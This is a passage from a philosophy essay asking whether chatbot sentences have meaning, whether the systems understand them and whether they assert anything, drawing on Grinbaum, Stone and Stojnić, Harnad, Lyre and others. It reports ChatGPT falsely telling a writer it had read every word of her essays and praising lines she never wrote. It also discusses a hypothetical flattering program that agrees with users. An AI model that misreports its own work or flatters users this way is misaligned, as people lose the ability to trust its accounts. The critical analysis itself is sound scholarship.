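Grinbaum also wrote and lectured on the subject for other audiences. Cairn.info lists his article "Talking to machines" in the September 2023 issue of *Études*, a French Jesuit review. On 27 November he lectured at the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic cultural centre in Paris. PhilEvents lists that lecture as *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe. La parole des machines*, a title he used again two years later at the École normale supérieure (ENS). ENS introduced him there as the book's author and as coordinator of AIOLIA, a European project on the ethics of AI in human cognition and behaviour.

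The national digital ethics committee endorsed several of the same ideas in its June 2023 opinion on generative AI. Grinbaum was a member, so this overlap doesn't show that the book had persuaded anyone. He and the committee both called for hidden marks in machine-made text, though of different kinds. The committee also asked designers to alter generated language no more than necessary, which matches his complaint about over-filtered chatbots. It went further than the book's published extracts by asking for filters that reduce projection.

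Their shared premise is that a language model has no access to what words mean. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about this for years, often in reply to a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called the models "stochastic parrots". The French philosopher Thibaut Giraud came closest to Grinbaum's wording when he opened *La Parole aux machines* (2025) with the claim that we have lost our monopoly on language. In his review, Anselin replied that this depends on what speaking is. In his view, machines now rival people at producing coherent text in a conversation, but it is less clear whether they speak if speaking requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social practices.

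People disagree about whether a chatbot's sentence has meaning, whether the system understands it and whether anyone asserts it. These are separate questions. When a departure board at a railway station shows "The 8.15 is cancelled", for example, the sentence has its ordinary meaning and the railway company is asserting that the train will not run, but the board understands nothing.

### Whether the sentence has meaning

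The committee held that generated text has only the meaning people project onto it. Bender and her colleagues had similarly held that readers tend to find coherent meaning in any fluent text, and that this meaning is an illusion when whatever produced the text meant nothing by it. Such views rest on an idea of the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained the meaning of words through speakers' intentions to affect their listeners' minds. If he was right, a text that nobody intended to communicate has no meaning of its own.

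Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots' sentences have meaning.
2. A sentence has meaning only if whoever produces it intends to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no intention to communicate.

Bender's group rejects claim 1. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject claim 3, because they consider ChatGPT a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject claim 2, mainly on evidence about people.

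Suppose a speaker means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. "Rats" still means rats, so the sentence is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz. In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child who is still at school but sends it to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. In both cases the words have their conventional English meaning, whatever the person who used them had in mind.

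This helps chatbots only if they produce words at all. A wave that happens to trace "Spain" in the sand has not written a word. For Stone and Stojnić, the difference lies in how the producer selects the word and where the producer got it. "Racket" is two words, one for sports equipment, which came from Arabic through French, and one for noise, which began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. During training, a model shifts its representation of "racket" one way when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby and another way near "din" and "banging", because this improves its predictions. It ends up with something like two separate entries and activates one of them when it generates text. The training texts connect each entry to the people who have used that word, whereas the wave has no connection to them.

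Their examples of slips show that a sentence can have a meaning its speaker did not intend, but not that a producer could lack intentions altogether. The quiz contestant and the doctor usually mean what they say, and listeners interpret their mistakes against that background. Stone and Stojnić's chess program is a better comparison. Its outputs are real chess moves because its designers made it act in accordance with the rules, although it does not intend to follow them.

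Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the chatbots' sentences to have meaning. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published her conversation with ChatGPT about which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT assured her that it was reading every word and praised lines she had never written. These statements are false, and a string of letters with no meaning cannot be false. Bender could answer that readers supply a meaning and then find it false. Stone and Stojnić think this reasoning, taken far enough, would require treating the meaning of human speech as an illusion too.

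In November 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules, regardless of the writer's intent. The proofs are therefore correct whether or not a speaker means them. Grinbaum's account of the machine can accommodate this, but it is awkward for the claim that meaning comes only from readers. A statement must mean something to be true or false, and a reader who misunderstood the theorem would not make it false.

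In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Durt, Froese and Fuchs reached a similar conclusion from the way people use language. They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its patterns of use, and that a large body of text preserves only part of that use, because people also use words while doing things in the world. A model can recombine the patterns in the text, much as an artist makes a collage from old pictures, and the result makes sense to people who share those patterns.

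Leif Weatherby, who teaches German literature and thought at New York University, goes further in *Language Machines* (2025). According to *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI* (Robots for the Rest of Us), he holds that language models have no minds or intentions and so prove that language requires neither. "Prove" is too strong, because someone who ties language to intention will deny that a chatbot's output is language, and the output alone cannot settle that disagreement. Manley, who interviewed Weatherby, connected his argument with structuralism, the older theory of language as a system of signs. The book has drawn reviews of a kind that is hard to find for Grinbaum's. Kirschenbaum (2025) called it rich and dense but "frankly difficult", and *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Crooked Timber, 2025) praised it as the most original book on language models its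 reviewer had read, while disagreeing with parts of it.

### Whether the system understands it

A sentence can have a meaning that its producer does not grasp, as with the departure board. Harnad, the cognitive scientist who formulated the symbol grounding problem in 1990, gives two reasons for thinking that this is true of chatbots. They appear in *Language writ large*, a dialogue with GPT-4 that he published in February 2025.

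Harnad's first reason is that a language model has never seen or handled anything. People can learn a new word from a definition, but the definition consists of other words, which are defined by still more words. The learner has to know what a few of them refer to by sensing and acting. Harnad therefore thinks learning from words depends on learning from things. His second reason is that it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, and he thinks a language model feels nothing.

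The two objections have to be considered separately when a machine has a body. The philosopher John Searle imagined following a program for Chinese conversation by hand and giving perfect answers without understanding any Chinese. Harnad accepts this argument against a chatbot, since Searle could do everything the program does, but not against a robot with human abilities, because Searle could not become the robot's senses and limbs by following instructions. Such a robot would meet the first objection but might still feel nothing, and Harnad admits that nobody knows what feeling adds to the ability to do things.

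Durt and colleagues deny that language models understand for a different reason, which is that the output can be explained without understanding. When Google's LaMDA model said it was deeply afraid of being switched off, a Google engineer took this as a sign of sentience. Durt and colleagues point out that this fear has been a cliché of computers in fiction at least since HAL 9000 pleaded for its mind in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so a model trained on human writing could be expected to repeat it. They are also dissatisfied with the usual argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because that argument does not explain how rearranging forms can produce a text that makes new sense.

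Evidence from inside the models can bear on an argument about the best explanation. Giraud relies on such evidence, and Anselin describes one of his examples. Researchers trained a model on chess games written as lists of moves and found artificial neurons whose activity depended on whether a particular piece stood on a particular square. When they forced those neurons to a different value, the model's next moves changed to fit a board without the piece. The model had therefore built a representation of the board from lists of moves alone, and it used that representation to choose its next moves.

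The result counts against the idea that a model merely combines words that often occur together. It is less certain that the result shows understanding of language in general, because chess is an unusually favourable case, for reasons Lyre (2024) explains in *Understanding AI*. A bishop is the piece that moves along diagonals, and it does not stand for anything outside the game, so a system that has learned the bishop's role has learned its whole meaning. The word "kettle" also has a role among other words, but it refers to actual kettles, so learning that role leaves out part of its meaning.

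Lyre, a philosopher at Magdeburg, divides grounding into three kinds, and a system can have more or less of each:

| Kind of grounding | What it consists of | How much language models have |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The role of a word among other words, such as the inference from "ants are insects" to "ants are animals" | A reasonable amount |
| Social | Taking part in a community's use of language | A little, through conversation |
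| Causal | Contact with the things that words refer to | Some, but only through texts by people who have that contact |

Lyre and Harnad disagree about the last row. Lyre thinks human writing is like a huge mirror of the world, from which a model can recover some of the world's structure. He cites a 2021 study that recovered the structure of human colour perception from models that had never perceived a colour. He therefore credits language models with understanding "in an elementary sense".

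Lyre also imagines Papageno, who grows up in a nearly bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone but no pictures. He considers this situation essentially the same as a language model's, and few people would say that Papageno understands nothing he reads. But Papageno has a body. He has held the telephone, felt the floor and been hungry, so he has some of the direct grounding that Harnad requires. Without that grounding, readers could no longer easily imagine him as a person who understands a book.

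Lyre expected systems that process images or control robots to gain more direct grounding, and he could already name some in 2024. This progress weakens Harnad's first objection. The committee's argument relied on the fact that generative systems work only with numbers, and it is less affected because a camera image also reaches a model as numbers. Someone who denies that generative systems understand for that reason will deny it of a robot too, and then has to explain why electrical signals in a brain are different.

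Giraud avoids this problem because he is a functionalist, who defines a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. He answers Searle that the person following the instructions is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Anselin admires the book but sees a tension in it, because Giraud describes language models as simulators rather than agents yet also discusses their autonomy in choosing values. Anselin also cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau, who warns against crediting a machine with an intelligence that really depends on what people do with its output. Her warning is close to Grinbaum's account of projection.

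### Whether anyone asserts it

To assert something is to put it forward as true, and other people can then hold the speaker to it. A railway company can make assertions through a departure board because its staff decided in advance what the board would show and when. Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers speak through a chatbot in the same way. When ChatGPT offered to help Guinzburg choose among "those pieces", no engineer had decided that it should refer to her essays.

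They leave open whether the chatbot itself asserts anything, but they give reasons for doubt. Training rewards texts that human raters prefer, and raters may like a text for reasons unrelated to its content. In one example, a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that they think it is P. A flattering program might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. The second answer makes little sense as a reply, but it keeps the agreeable "yes". Such a program has learned to favor certain words, which is different from intending to communicate a particular claim.

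Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT makes assertions, asks questions and gives commands. To account for this, they propose changing the philosophy of language so that it no longer takes human minds as the model for every speaker. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's intention to communicate would consist of.

| Author | Does the sentence have meaning? | Does the system understand it? | Does the system assert it? |
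|---|---|---|---|
| Grinbaum | Only for the people who read it | No | No |
| Durt and colleagues | Yes, through patterns of use | No | No |
| Harnad | Not his main question | No | Not his main question |
| Lyre | Yes | Yes, in an elementary sense | Not his main question |
| Giraud | Not his main question | Possibly, since it has internal representations | Doubtful, since he calls it a simulator |
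| Weatherby | Yes | No | No |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Their argument does not require it | Left open, with reasons for doubt |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Grinbaum takes a position on all three points, but his argument about responsibility depends only on the last. He could accept that generated sentences have their ordinary meaning and still hold that the machine contains no speaker who can answer for them. He could even accept Lyre's claim that the models have some elementary understanding, because Lyre compares the social grounding of the strongest models only with that of young children. Cappelen and Dever pose a more serious challenge, since a machine that really makes assertions is at least a candidate for blame.

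Accepting that the sentences have meaning would also make his idea of projection more precise. A user who reads "The kettle is boiling" in a machine's output can understand the sentence correctly, and is mistaken only in imagining somebody who believes it. Durt and colleagues ask readers to keep understanding a sentence separate from imagining somebody behind it. They explain that this is difficult because, until recently, nearly every complex text had an author, so imagining one became part of understanding a text.

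### Evidence on projection

Durt and colleagues support this with two older works in psychology that are relevant to chatbots but not about them. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute agency even to geometric shapes that move in seemingly intentional ways. A theory published in 2007 holds that lonely and socially isolated people are especially likely to see human qualities in things.

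Their own trial with GPT-3 comes closer. They gave it a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic that asked people to describe any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and they found its answer easy to identify with. This shows that a report of experience can be convincing even when nobody had the experience. However, it is a single answer, and its readers were the researchers themselves.

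Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT shows a user testing projection. She asked early on how it would know which essays were best, and it replied that it would read them as an editor would. She became suspicious when its comments left out Madonna and Instagram, which she expected it to mention. Her doubts came from checking the answers against essays she knew well, and a user asking about an unfamiliar subject cannot do that.

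These cases make projection plausible, but they do not provide the measurements that the committee found missing in 2021. Counting the verbs people use would not be enough, because people can say that something "found" a result without believing that it was looking for one. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that GPT-5 "found" him almost a dozen holiday camps for his children, but people use the same verb for blood tests.
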